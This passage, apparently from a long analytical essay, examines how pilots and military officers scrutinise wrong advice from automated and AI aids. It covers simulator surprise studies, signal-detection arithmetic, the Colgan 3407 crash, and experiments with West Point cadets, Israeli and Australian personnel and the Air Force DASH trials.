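- *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested a language model that adapted the form of its guidance to eight pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit. The comparison conditions were guidance in a randomly chosen form and a plain checklist. The random guidance could be awkwardly presented, but its instructions came from the same fixed text.
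- CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a European trial in September and October 2025. Twenty-one commercial pilots used an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing in a simulator. The researchers wanted to know how much pilots must understand about the AI in order to trust it, and how it affects their workload and awareness of the situation.
- Stanford University (2026) reports on an iPad assistant for emergencies that its developers tested in a simulator and a Learjet. It searches checklists and manuals and returns guidance within seconds.

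The assistant saves time in an emergency by going straight to one page, but the pilot loses the chance to notice, while leafing through a manual, that the checklist he had in mind doesn't fit the fault. To test whether this loss matters, the developers could have the assistant return the checklist for a similar but different fault in, say, one simulated emergency out of ten, and count how many pilots notice.

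Conversation might also change how people judge advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments mostly used fixed formats, such as a yes-or-no cue or a static explanation. Free conversation gives people more information about how competent the adviser is, but also exposes them to rhetoric and displays of authority. A pilot who asks the assistant why it recommends Hanover may discover that it did not account for the traffic, or may get a fluent argument for going there.

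So far, the evidence that pilots over-rely on AI advice comes mainly from studies of older alarms and planning tools, plus one small study of a hand-tuned formula. The results point in the same direction, and there is no obvious reason to expect pilots to be more sceptical of an aid that can talk. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives pilots the same wrong advice from a language model on many flights and compares the results with those of an unaided group.

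### Whether following the aid is a mistake

If an aid is usually right and checking takes effort, a sensible person will not check everything, and so will miss some errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reviews experiments on trust, which found that people rely more on systems they have heard or seen to be accurate, as a sensible person would.

A check is worth making when

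p × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss if the person follows it, and c is the cost of checking. This assumes that the check would reveal the error. With advice that is wrong 6 percent of the time, checking pays if the loss is more than about 17 times the cost of the check.

Skitka's students had some excuse by this standard, because they were busy with the joystick and pressing a wrong button did no harm. Compared with the unaided group, they got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right and about six more of the 12 where the aid was wrong, wrong. If all mistakes count equally, they did better overall with the aid. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping only once it was wrong on about 20 percent of events.

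If each mistake on the 12 faulty events were about twice as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the aid would have done more harm than good even at its actual reliability. In aviation, the rare case in which an instrument system gives the crew wrong information may well be much more harmful than a routine slip.

The pilots' response to the false engine fire warning is harder to excuse. Checking a few more indicators takes seconds, and skipping that check can mean shutting down a working engine. Checking takes effort and also adds risk, because delay is dangerous if the fire is real. But when they had time to think, the pilots themselves said they would want more evidence.

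In the Hamburg scenario the pilots were under no time pressure, and a radio call to ask about traffic at Hanover would have taken almost no effort. Because the system did not account for traffic, it might recommend a good airport 95 times out of 100 and still be no help whenever traffic was the deciding factor. A pilot can reasonably trust such a system on fuel and weather but still has to consider everything it leaves out.

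Some evidence suggests that pilots already check information more carefully when the stakes are higher. In the NASA study of professional crews, an event's importance was one of the best predictors of how well the pilots handled it. Yet an engine fire is among the most important cockpit events, and nearly every pilot in the 1998 experiment acted on a false indication of one.

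## Why an expected failure is easier to catch

The FAA acknowledged in a 2015 circular that many pilots in simulator sessions are "hypervigilant in their search for cues". Airlines seldom run a session in which nothing goes wrong, so a pilot who hears an odd remark from the cabin assumes that it matters. On scheduled flights he hears odd remarks every week, and nearly all of them mean nothing. A crew that catches a false load sheet in the simulator may therefore miss the same error at work.

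### Familiar and unfamiliar emergencies

Stephen Casner, the NASA psychologist who tested pilots with failed instruments, also studied how pilots handle unexpected emergencies. He and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published the results in 2013. Eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots flew a realistic simulator and faced a stall (the wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle), wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure. The researchers presented these emergencies both as airline training does and in circumstances the pilots had not practised.

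All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. In the unfamiliar versions, they often struggled or made critical errors. They also took longer to respond and varied much more in what they did.

Conventional drills give away a good deal in each case:

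- **Stall.** The pilot slows the aircraft on the instructor's word and waits for the warning. He knows that it will be a stall before the warning starts, so he only has to carry out the recovery.
- **Wind shear.** The briefing or the weather report usually suggests what is coming, so the pilot doesn't have to work out why his airspeed is changing.
- **Engine failure.** Instructors like to fail an engine late in the take-off run, when it is too late to stop, and pilots wait for it there. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* notes that pilots in a simulator quickly interpret the slightest abnormality during take-off as an engine failure.

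Casner said that people in emergency drills often "know exactly what's coming and when". The FAA made the same complaint about its own proficiency check in 1978. Geven added that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, which the drills don't let them practise.

However, the emergencies in the experiment were both unexpected and different in appearance from the ones in training. Some pilots might have struggled with an unfamiliar version even if someone had warned them. The researchers also did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

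### The same stall with and without a warning

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues dealt with both problems by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice. They taught the pilots the recovery procedure and let them practise it on eight other upsets, such as a steep dive. For the expected stall, they told each pilot it would come after three minutes, as he crossed a landmark.

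Before the surprise stall, the researchers led the pilot to believe that stall practice was over and that the next part of the session was about illusions of movement. They asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. While he looked down, a strong tailwind cut his airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Some pilots got the surprise stall first and others got the expected one.

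The researchers used the flight data to check each recovery against four criteria, such as whether the pilot began by pushing the nose down. No pilot met more criteria when surprised. Six met the same number, six met one fewer, three met two fewer and five met three fewer, an average of 1.35 fewer. Still, every pilot recovered without losing a dramatic amount of height.

The pilots did not report significantly more anxiety in the surprise stall, so panic probably doesn't explain the result. One said he had a different "mental image" of the coming task and had to switch. Pilots also said believing a new phase had started took them out of "performance mode". This matters for any test of scrutiny, because a pilot in a line operational evaluation (LOE) is likely to stay in performance mode from briefing to debriefing.

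Distraction may explain part of the loss, since the pilots were looking away from their instruments only in the surprise stall. Surprise may also interfere with checking. PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan* describes an experiment in which 22 private and other non-airline pilots faced stalls and engine failures, some with a warning in the briefing and some without.

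A later study from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, used a surprise stall to compare two kinds of training. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues trained two groups of 20 airline pilots. One group slowed the aircraft into a stall themselves, continuing through the alarms. The other took over from a paused simulation and had to recover at once. Every pilot faced an announced stall before the training and a surprise stall after it, when a gust hit while the pilot was changing an autopilot setting.

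The two groups reacted about equally fast. Across both, the average reaction time was about 1.3 seconds in the announced stall and 2.4 seconds in the surprise stall. The researchers started the clock at the stall warning in one test and at the gust in the other, so the two times can't be compared to measure the effect of surprise.

The same study ended with a short recognition test that is closer to the problem of false information. The pilots saw six situations and had to say whether each was a stall. Two included a false alarm from the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. When the false alarm came in level flight, 87 percent of the pilots correctly answered that there was no stall, even though the researchers had covered the speed display. In the 1998 experiment, almost every pilot acted on a false fire message. The alarms and tasks were too different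 for a precise comparison, but the TNO pilots had a great advantage because somebody had just asked them whether the warning was true.

These experiments mainly show that surprise makes pilots worse at handling an obvious failure. Expectation probably matters even more for false information, because a pilot may have no other reason to look for the error.

### Why the same cue means less at work

Suppose a pilot or staff officer notices a cue, such as a number that looks a little high, that is 20 times more likely to appear with false information than with true. For example, it might appear with 40 percent of false items and 2 percent of true ones. Suppose also that half of the items are false in a rehearsal and one in 1,000 is false at work.

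| | Rehearsal | Work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Items received | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| False items | 500 | 100 |
| False items with the cue | 200 | 40 |
| True items with the cue | 10 | 1,998 |
| Chance that an item with the cue is false | 95% | 2% |

The cue multiplies the odds that the information is false by 20, whatever they were before. In the rehearsal, odds of 1 to 1 become 20 to 1, while at work, odds of 1 to 999 become 20 to 999, or about 1 to 50.

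Few rehearsals contain this much false information, although participants may believe that half of the *odd-looking* items are false. But the effect is large even with fewer errors. If one item in 50 is false, an item with the cue has a 29 percent chance of being false, about 15 times the chance at work.

A person who reasons the same way in both settings may check a number in a rehearsal but leave it unchecked at work, because they expect errors more in the rehearsal. If they think the number has a 95 percent chance of being wrong, a check is worth making for almost any error that would do more harm than the time and effort of checking. At 2 percent, the harm has to be about 51 times as great. If a call to the dispatcher takes three minutes, the error must do as much harm as a delay of about two and a half hours to justify the call.

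A wrong take-off weight can do far more harm than that, so the pilot should still call. The calculation explains why people check less at work, but it doesn't justify skipping an easy check on a number that is dangerous to get wrong. But a pilot who calls every time he notices this cue will find nothing wrong about 49 times out of 50, and it is hard to keep up a habit that so rarely seems to help.

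Rarity also makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. After later experiments with X-ray images of luggage, Wolfe's team concluded that rarity mainly makes searchers more willing to answer "nothing there", without making them much worse at telling targets from clutter.

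If the same is true of staffs, a rehearsal can measure their ability correctly and still badly overstate how many errors they catch at work. A staff that rejects 90 percent of wrong recommendations and 30 percent of sound ones in rehearsal has a sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell the two apart, of 1.8. It could hardly function if it rejected 30 percent of sound advice at work. If it becomes more trusting there and rejects only 1 percent of sound advice, with the same sensitivity, the share of wrong recommendations it rejects will fall by two-thirds, to about 30 percent.

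Suspicion can also make people reject true information during a rehearsal. In a cyber exercise at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, participants ignored a genuine opening email because they thought it was phishing. Their guess was reasonable in an exercise about cyber attacks, but they could have asked the organisers whether the email was real. A brigade staff that expects tricks might reject a true report that a bridge is standing and send its tanks on a long detour.

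### Making a failure less expected

The easiest remedy is to keep the timing secret, though the crew will still know to expect a failure. A crew that expects one problem somewhere in a four-hour session has to stay alert throughout, and may check more paperwork than a crew that knows the problem will come on take-off.

Planting the error when the crew thinks the test is over would be better. The scenario could have an obvious engine fault on the first flight and a false load sheet in the papers for the second. The 2017 stall experiment worked partly because the pilots believed the researchers had moved on to something else. But a cover story works only until the pilots hear about it from their colleagues, and if an airline keeps misleading its pilots about what a session is for, they may stop believing its briefings.

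Airlines could also run sessions in which nothing goes wrong. If a crew handles 50 pieces of information per session and exactly one is false, planting the error in only one session out of ten lowers the share of false items from one in 50 to one in 500. An item that shows the cue from the earlier calculation then has about a 4 percent chance of being false, close to the 2 percent at work.

Planting the false sheet in only one session in ten is expensive. An airline that wanted 299 crews to face it, enough to show a miss rate below 1 percent if every crew caught it, would need 2,990 sessions. Nine crews out of ten would spend their simulator time on an ordinary flight, and they would relax only after several such sessions. A cheaper version would keep the obvious failures, which pilots need to practise anyway, and plant false information in only a few sessions. Pilots would still expect something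 to go wrong, but they would mostly be watching for engine trouble. A military exercise can more easily mix false reports in with true ones, because a headquarters may receive hundreds of true messages in a few days.

Varying the scenarios has the best experimental support as training. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018), 20 airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type that most of them seldom flew. Two groups of ten practised engine and rudder failures. The control group knew what would fail and repeated each exercise several times. For the other group, the researchers mixed up the failures, varied details such as the wind, and at first said only that a malfunction would occur.

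In a later test, pilots unexpectedly faced an engine failure combined with a rudder failure. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Four others in the control group lost control in flight.

The researchers also tested both groups with a false instrument reading. From lift-off, the displayed airspeed fell away from the true airspeed by one knot every second. The pilots could detect the error by comparing the display with the ground speed, the angle of the nose or the feel of the controls. Those who identified the fault took an average of 118 seconds after varied practice and 136 seconds after predictable practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One pilot with varied practice never identified it.

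Varied practice helped pilots with the kinds of failure they had practised, but there is no good evidence that it made them more sceptical of their instruments. Each group had ten pilots, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. An airline that wants its crews to question load sheets should probably vary the errors in the paperwork, because varied engine failures may not have the same effect.

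Armed forces also use no-notice exercises, in which the staff learns of the exercise only when it begins. Strategic Air Command's inspectors used to arrive at bomber bases unannounced and order the crews to prepare as if for war. No-notice exercises are a good way to find out whether the aircraft are ready and people answer their phones. They also prevent a commander from putting the best officers on shift or having them study the likely scenario beforehand.

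An unannounced exercise is no longer a surprise once it has started. The messages carry exercise markings, so the staff knows that organisers wrote them and can be as suspicious as in a scheduled exercise. Without the markings, the staff would treat a false report more as it would in an operation, but someone might also act on it as if it were real. After simulated attack data caused a false alarm at NORAD in 1979, few commanders would want such data to look completely real.

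### Whether rehearsal scores predict conduct at work

The most direct way to test whether simulator scores predict performance on scheduled flights would be to score crews in the simulator and then observe the same crews on those flights. Line operations safety audits (LOSA) already put trained observers in the cockpit, but airlines promise crews confidentiality. An airline that keeps this promise cannot tell whether the captain who skipped a check on a scheduled flight in June is the one who missed a false load sheet in the simulator in March. If the airline linked the two records, crews would have a reason to behave differently in front of the observer.

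An airline could still compare groups without using names. Observers could record whether crews compared the load sheet with the cabin count on 200 ordinary flights, and evaluators could record the same thing in 200 simulator sessions. If 90 percent of crews made the comparison in the simulator but only 40 percent did so on ordinary flights, the simulator results would overstate how often crews normally make it. Nobody would have to plant an error on an ordinary flight, because the observers would record only whether crews made the comparison.

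*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports that crews did not detect, or did not respond to, about 45 percent of the errors that observers recorded on normal flights during Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA). These were the crews' own errors, many of them trivial, so the figure is not an estimate of how often crews would miss a false load sheet. But the crews knew an observer was sitting behind them, and they probably don't do better when nobody is there.

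Ordinary flights also contain too few emergencies to show how crews handle them. Flight Safety Foundation (2010) quotes Dave Carbaugh, a chief pilot at Boeing, as warning that experience alone can't show whether a pilot would cope with a stall, which rarely happens on scheduled flights. Airlines therefore need both audits to learn about routine habits and simulators to learn about rare events.

A study of supermarket cashiers suggests caution about test scores. In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared how fast cashiers worked in a short test, when they knew they should do their best, with their ordinary speed as recorded by the tills. The two speeds were only weakly related. Flying is a very different job, but a simulator check may likewise show what pilots can do when they try hard rather than what they usually do.

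### Colgan Air Flight 3407

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled while approaching Buffalo, New York, and crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The stick shaker had warned the pilots that the aircraft was too slow. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled the control column back. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named his response as the probable cause.

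The captain had practised recovering from stalls. In training at the time, pilots usually knew that a stall was coming, approached it gradually, and tried to lose as little height as possible while recovering. The NTSB concluded that this had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall. Carbaugh says in the Flight Safety Foundation article that the natural reaction in a stall is to keep pulling back on the controls. A pilot who expects the stall has time to remember not to pull, so an announced drill can't show whether he has overcome this reaction.

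The crew had also missed a less obvious error. A switch for icing conditions was on, which made the stall warning begin at a higher speed, but the pilots were using landing speeds for an aircraft without ice. The warning began at 131 knots, although their planned landing speed was 118. The usual stall drill would not have tested whether they noticed this mismatch, but a line-oriented session that included it could have.

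The captain's test record is hard to interpret. He had failed several flight tests earlier in his career, which might have been a warning. But he later passed the tests that qualified him on this aircraft, and those passes did not predict how he would respond to an unexpected stall.

A single accident can't show how much the predictable training mattered. Sturgess (2023) surveyed 47 airline pilots, and their answers raised questions about stall training. But Sturgess also traced contributing causes to the airline and its regulators. Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015), in *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, had the same difficulty explaining the 212 crew errors they identified in 12 airline accidents. They could not separate the effects of stress from those of workload, time pressure, uncertainty and lack of practice, because crews in an emergency usually face some combination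 of them.

### The missing evidence

Aviation authorities have since called for surprise in upset training. This seems sensible, but nobody appears to have shown that pilots who do well in surprise sessions catch more errors on scheduled flights months later. The TNO researchers call their surprise stall a "quasi-transfer" test because the pilots took it in the simulator they had just trained in. The varied-practice experiment also tested its pilots soon after training. Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by Gillen of training for startling events, in which 20 crews of active pilots from a major US airline flew each of two scenarios. Gillen suggested further research on whether such training works over longer intervals.

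In Wolfe's search experiments, volunteers who were briefly shown frequent targets, with feedback on their mistakes, missed fewer of the rare targets that followed. A pilot who missed a false load sheet in the simulator may likewise read load sheets more carefully for the next week. It is unknown whether he would still do so six months later, but an airline could find out by having observers record how often pilots check the cabin count at different intervals after training.

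There seems to be no published comparison of the errors military staffs catch in exercises with those they catch in operations. An army could make a rough one by going through a headquarters' log after a deployment, finding the reports that later proved false, and counting how many the staff had questioned before relying on them. The count would leave out false reports that nobody discovered, so it would probably make the staff look more careful than it was.

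## How officers have handled AI advice in experiments and exercises

Most of the evidence on how people handle wrong machine advice comes from pilots and students. Since 2022 researchers have also tested members of the public, cadets and serving soldiers on military tasks, with advice labelled as coming from an AI system. The results seem to conflict. West Point cadets seldom followed wrong AI advice, Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when a machine recommended them, and Australian trainee officers behaved much the same whether or not the advice was labelled as AI. Exercises with working AI tools have mostly measured the quality of the tools' plans rather than whether officers catch bad advice.

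### The aircraft identification task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, which they could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

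In most rounds, after giving a first answer, the participant received advice from a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The message described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" for the task or as still undergoing it. The participant then kept or changed the first answer.

Participants worked alone, and the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. An algorithm described as well tested was wrong as often as one described as "still undergoing testing". The researchers don't report warning anyone that the advice might be wrong, although the second description hinted at it.

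People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they changed their answer more often for the algorithm than for the human.

Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how much people already knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people at each level changed their answer on an algorithm's advice. The estimate rose from 20 percent for people with the least background to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

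The curve shows who changes their answer to follow an algorithm, not who fails to catch its errors. Someone who changes a wrong answer because of good advice has used the algorithm well. The drop from 25 to 16 percent could mean that experienced people judge advice better, or only that they are more stubborn. Few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 got both quiz questions about AI completely right.

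### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time the researchers separately analysed rounds in which the AI advice was wrong and the participant could have seen that it was. They excluded the harder rounds from this analysis because one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice.

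| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The third row gives the headline result, but the fourth is the better measure of scrutiny. About half the rounds behind the third row contained correct advice, which nobody could wrongly follow. (The figures for changed answers are less certain. Kahn and colleagues also give them as 6.5 and 11.6 percent, without explaining the difference. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often on either set of figures.)

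Even the fourth row probably makes both groups look better than they were. Wrong advice can only mislead people whose first answer was right, since it matches the answer of anyone who was already wrong. If people did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets abandoned a correct answer about 11 percent of the time when the algorithm contradicted it, and the public about 35 percent. These figures are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

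A practice score of 52 percent is also close to chance on a question with two answers. Many of the young people in the public sample may have been guessing, and a person who is guessing has little reason to resist an adviser. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and for each person contributing several rounds. The gap between the groups was still statistically significant, with a probability of about 1 percent that chance alone would produce one so large. Skill therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of it.

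Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than similar members of the public. They think military education and exposure to AI may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* goes further than the experiment allows, because the experiment didn't compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets also differed from the public sample in that they all attended one American academy, were mostly men, and took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar.

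The researchers' analysis gives some reason to doubt that knowledge of AI explains the difference between the groups. The cadets scored much higher on the AI background index (0.41 against 0.25), but once the researchers accounted for group membership, neither that index nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may have mattered, such as having practice in making decisions under pressure or taking the task more seriously.

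Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such a description is sensible in general, but in this experiment it did not help cadets tell right advice from wrong. A real system with an excellent test record will also sometimes be wrong, and an officer who trusts it because of that record may be least careful when it is wrong.

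### Counting rejected good advice

Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, which they define as failing to follow correct AI advice. Cadets did this in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 45.1 percent. The researchers conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

That conclusion is doubtful. The cadets' figure is 229 rounds out of 516. The design would produce about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, so the 516 seem to include nearly all of them, even those in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. The advice was right in about 258 rounds. If cadets had rejected it in 229 of those, they would have turned down good advice almost nine times in ten. It is much more likely that in most of the 229 rounds the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

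The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. To measure aversion properly, they would need to count only the rounds in which the participant was wrong at first and the algorithm was right. The experiment is good evidence that cadets followed less bad advice, but without that count it can't reliably show how much good advice they failed to use.

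### Israeli personnel and strike recommendations

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used a task much closer to a real military decision. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*), they built a detailed replica of an AI system that supports military targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

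Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describe an experimental survey in which personnel assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers, though the difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detail about the intelligence. He found no automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

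This result is valuable because the participants were military personnel and the interface resembled one in use. Many legal scholars have assumed that officers will approve whatever a targeting system recommends, and Shereshevsky is right that these scholars often had no evidence for this.

But officers who prefer human advice may still scrutinize both kinds poorly. Suppose an officer receives 100 faulty recommendations from analysts and another 100 from a machine, and approves 90 of the analysts' and 70 of the machine's. Comparing the two sources would show algorithm aversion, even though the officer accepted 70 percent of the machine's errors. Shereshevsky's summary covers how readily people approved strikes, but not what share of wrong recommendations they rejected.

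The effect of explanations is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. An officer who can see that a building is a target because of a phone signal from last month can check that reason and may notice that the signal is old. But the same detail could also make a mistaken recommendation more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which overly simple or very demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

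The summaries don't mention any warning to participants that the system might be wrong, but Israeli soldiers may not have needed one. Press reports in 2024 described officers in Gaza approving targets from Lavender, an Israeli AI system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Even so, anyone who had followed the controversy would have known what a question about AI targeting was meant to test, and some participants may have been more careful in the survey as a result.

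### Labels that trainee officers ignored

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, most directly compares the effects of correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy acted as gunners with a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers, and either clicked a mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. The rules allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

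Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and captions like those produced by object-recognition software. The captions were sometimes wrong. The researchers had told the trainees, who each decided alone, that the labels could be inaccurate.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision, even when the labels were correct. Dobos and colleagues think that the trainees trusted their own eyes and that the warning may have led some to ignore the labels entirely.

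In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, and the trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when it was a camera. If the researchers used the usual logistic model, their estimates imply that in the clearer footage about 93 percent of decisions were right with the rifle and only about 29 percent with the camera. A label that correctly identified the camera could have prevented many mistaken shots, but there is no sign that it did. In the other set, trainees were right about 95 percent of the time in the clearer footage, so labels could have improved their decisions only slightly.

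The experiment had 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. If the trainees avoided automation bias by ignoring the labels, an army would gain nothing from buying them such software.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is over terms, because the studies measured different things. Horowitz and Kahn counted changes of answer. Kahn and colleagues counted changes from right to wrong on an algorithm's advice. Shereshevsky and colleagues compared approval of AI advice with approval of human advice, and Dobos and colleagues compared decisions with and without labels. A person could behave the same way in all four experiments and look biased in one, averse in another and indifferent in a third.

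The results on human versus AI advice are more consistent than they look. In the nine-country survey, people also deferred most often to a human analyst, if the analyst was well trained. Most Israeli soldiers presumably regard their intelligence officers as well trained. The cadets treated human and AI advisers about equally, but all they were told about either was one sentence on its testing.

Participants could see more for themselves in some tasks than in others. Australian trainees watched the stranger directly, so they learned little from a caption that they couldn't judge on their own. People who had seven seconds to study a partly hidden aircraft had weaker evidence of their own. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. An officer who assesses a building from an intelligence summary may have no independent view of it, so the obvious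 way to be careful is to refuse.

Refusing the advice also has different consequences in each task. Someone identifying an aircraft has to choose an answer, and either one could get people killed. An officer who declines a strike leaves things as they are, and Kahn and colleagues point to research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. The Israeli personnel might therefore have been reluctant partly because they did not want to kill civilians on a machine's word. The reverse case, in which the machine recommends calling off a strike that human analysts support, would be worth testing. Officers averse to algorithms should resist that advice too, whereas those mainly averse to causing harm might welcome it.

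Participants knew that no aircraft would crash and nobody would die, though a vivid scenario about civilian deaths may have made the Israeli personnel think harder than a series of aircraft silhouettes would have. It is unclear whether real danger would make people more or less likely to accept a system's advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, shot down an Iranian airliner, and Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of people rejecting correct information from the ship's Aegis system.

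Experience could matter as well, but the experiments don't separate its different kinds. Cadets have studied AI and completed basic military training, but few have commanded anyone in combat. Horowitz, who served in the Pentagon before this research, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". A general index of AI knowledge also doesn't measure the experience of an officer who has used one targeting system every day for a year. He may know exactly when the system goes wrong, or he may have stopped checking it because it rarely does.

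Time pressure also differs between the experiment and real targeting work. The aircraft task hurried people through each first answer, but the whole survey took a typical cadet 12 minutes. Shereshevsky suggests that a traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. One officer reviewing 50 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. The officer might be sceptical of the first few targets but much less so by the fortieth, and an experiment of 10 or 12 quick decisions could not detect that change.

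### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested AI tools with battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, in a series of events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The tools suggest courses of action, such as which aircraft to send against a new target. In DASH 2, in 2025, the tools produced thousands of options, some of them invalid. In DASH 3, the Air Force rated 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans that people produced without AI.

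The tool's figures are impressive, but they compare the best of several tools with people in general, and the best performer in any group has usually had some luck. Viability is also a fairly low standard, because a workable plan can still waste fuel or expose a crew to needless danger.

The figures measure the quality of the advice, not how well battle managers examined it. Suppose a battle manager always accepted the best tool's first suggestion without reading it, and 97 percent of those suggestions were viable. He would use an invalid plan about once in 33 decisions. If he wrote his own plans and did no better than the people in DASH 3, about half would fail. On these numbers, blind acceptance would produce better results than unaided work, so good overall results are not evidence that battle managers checked the advice.

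To measure scrutiny, the Air Force would have to count how many invalid options battle managers rejected. Evaluators already had to judge which plans were viable, so much of the work was done. But the Air Force doesn't appear to have published such a count for DASH 2, DASH 3, or any later event in the series.

A catch rate from DASH 2 would also be a poor guide to how often people would catch a better tool's errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Like pilots on scheduled flights, battle managers who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one. The few errors that a better tool makes may also be subtler. Battle managers can easily reject a plan that sends a tanker to bomb a bridge, but they would have to check the weather to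 notice that a plan sends an aircraft whose sensor can't see through that day's cloud.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used an AI tool for longer. Before 2026 it was using the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. As with DASH, this measures what the staff and the tool achieved together. With the smaller staff, far fewer people handle each piece of information before it reaches the commander. Some of those 2,000 only moved data from one place to another, but a clerk who copies coordinates by hand can notice an obvious error, such as a location in the sea.

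### Individuals and staffs

| | Participants | Warned that advice could be wrong? | Alone or together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | No explicit warning reported, though some advisers were "still undergoing testing" | Alone |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, compared with 702 of those adults | The same | Alone |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | None mentioned in the abstract | Apparently alone |
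| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Yes | Alone |
| DASH 2 and DASH 3 | Battle managers | They knew that the tools were experimental | In teams |

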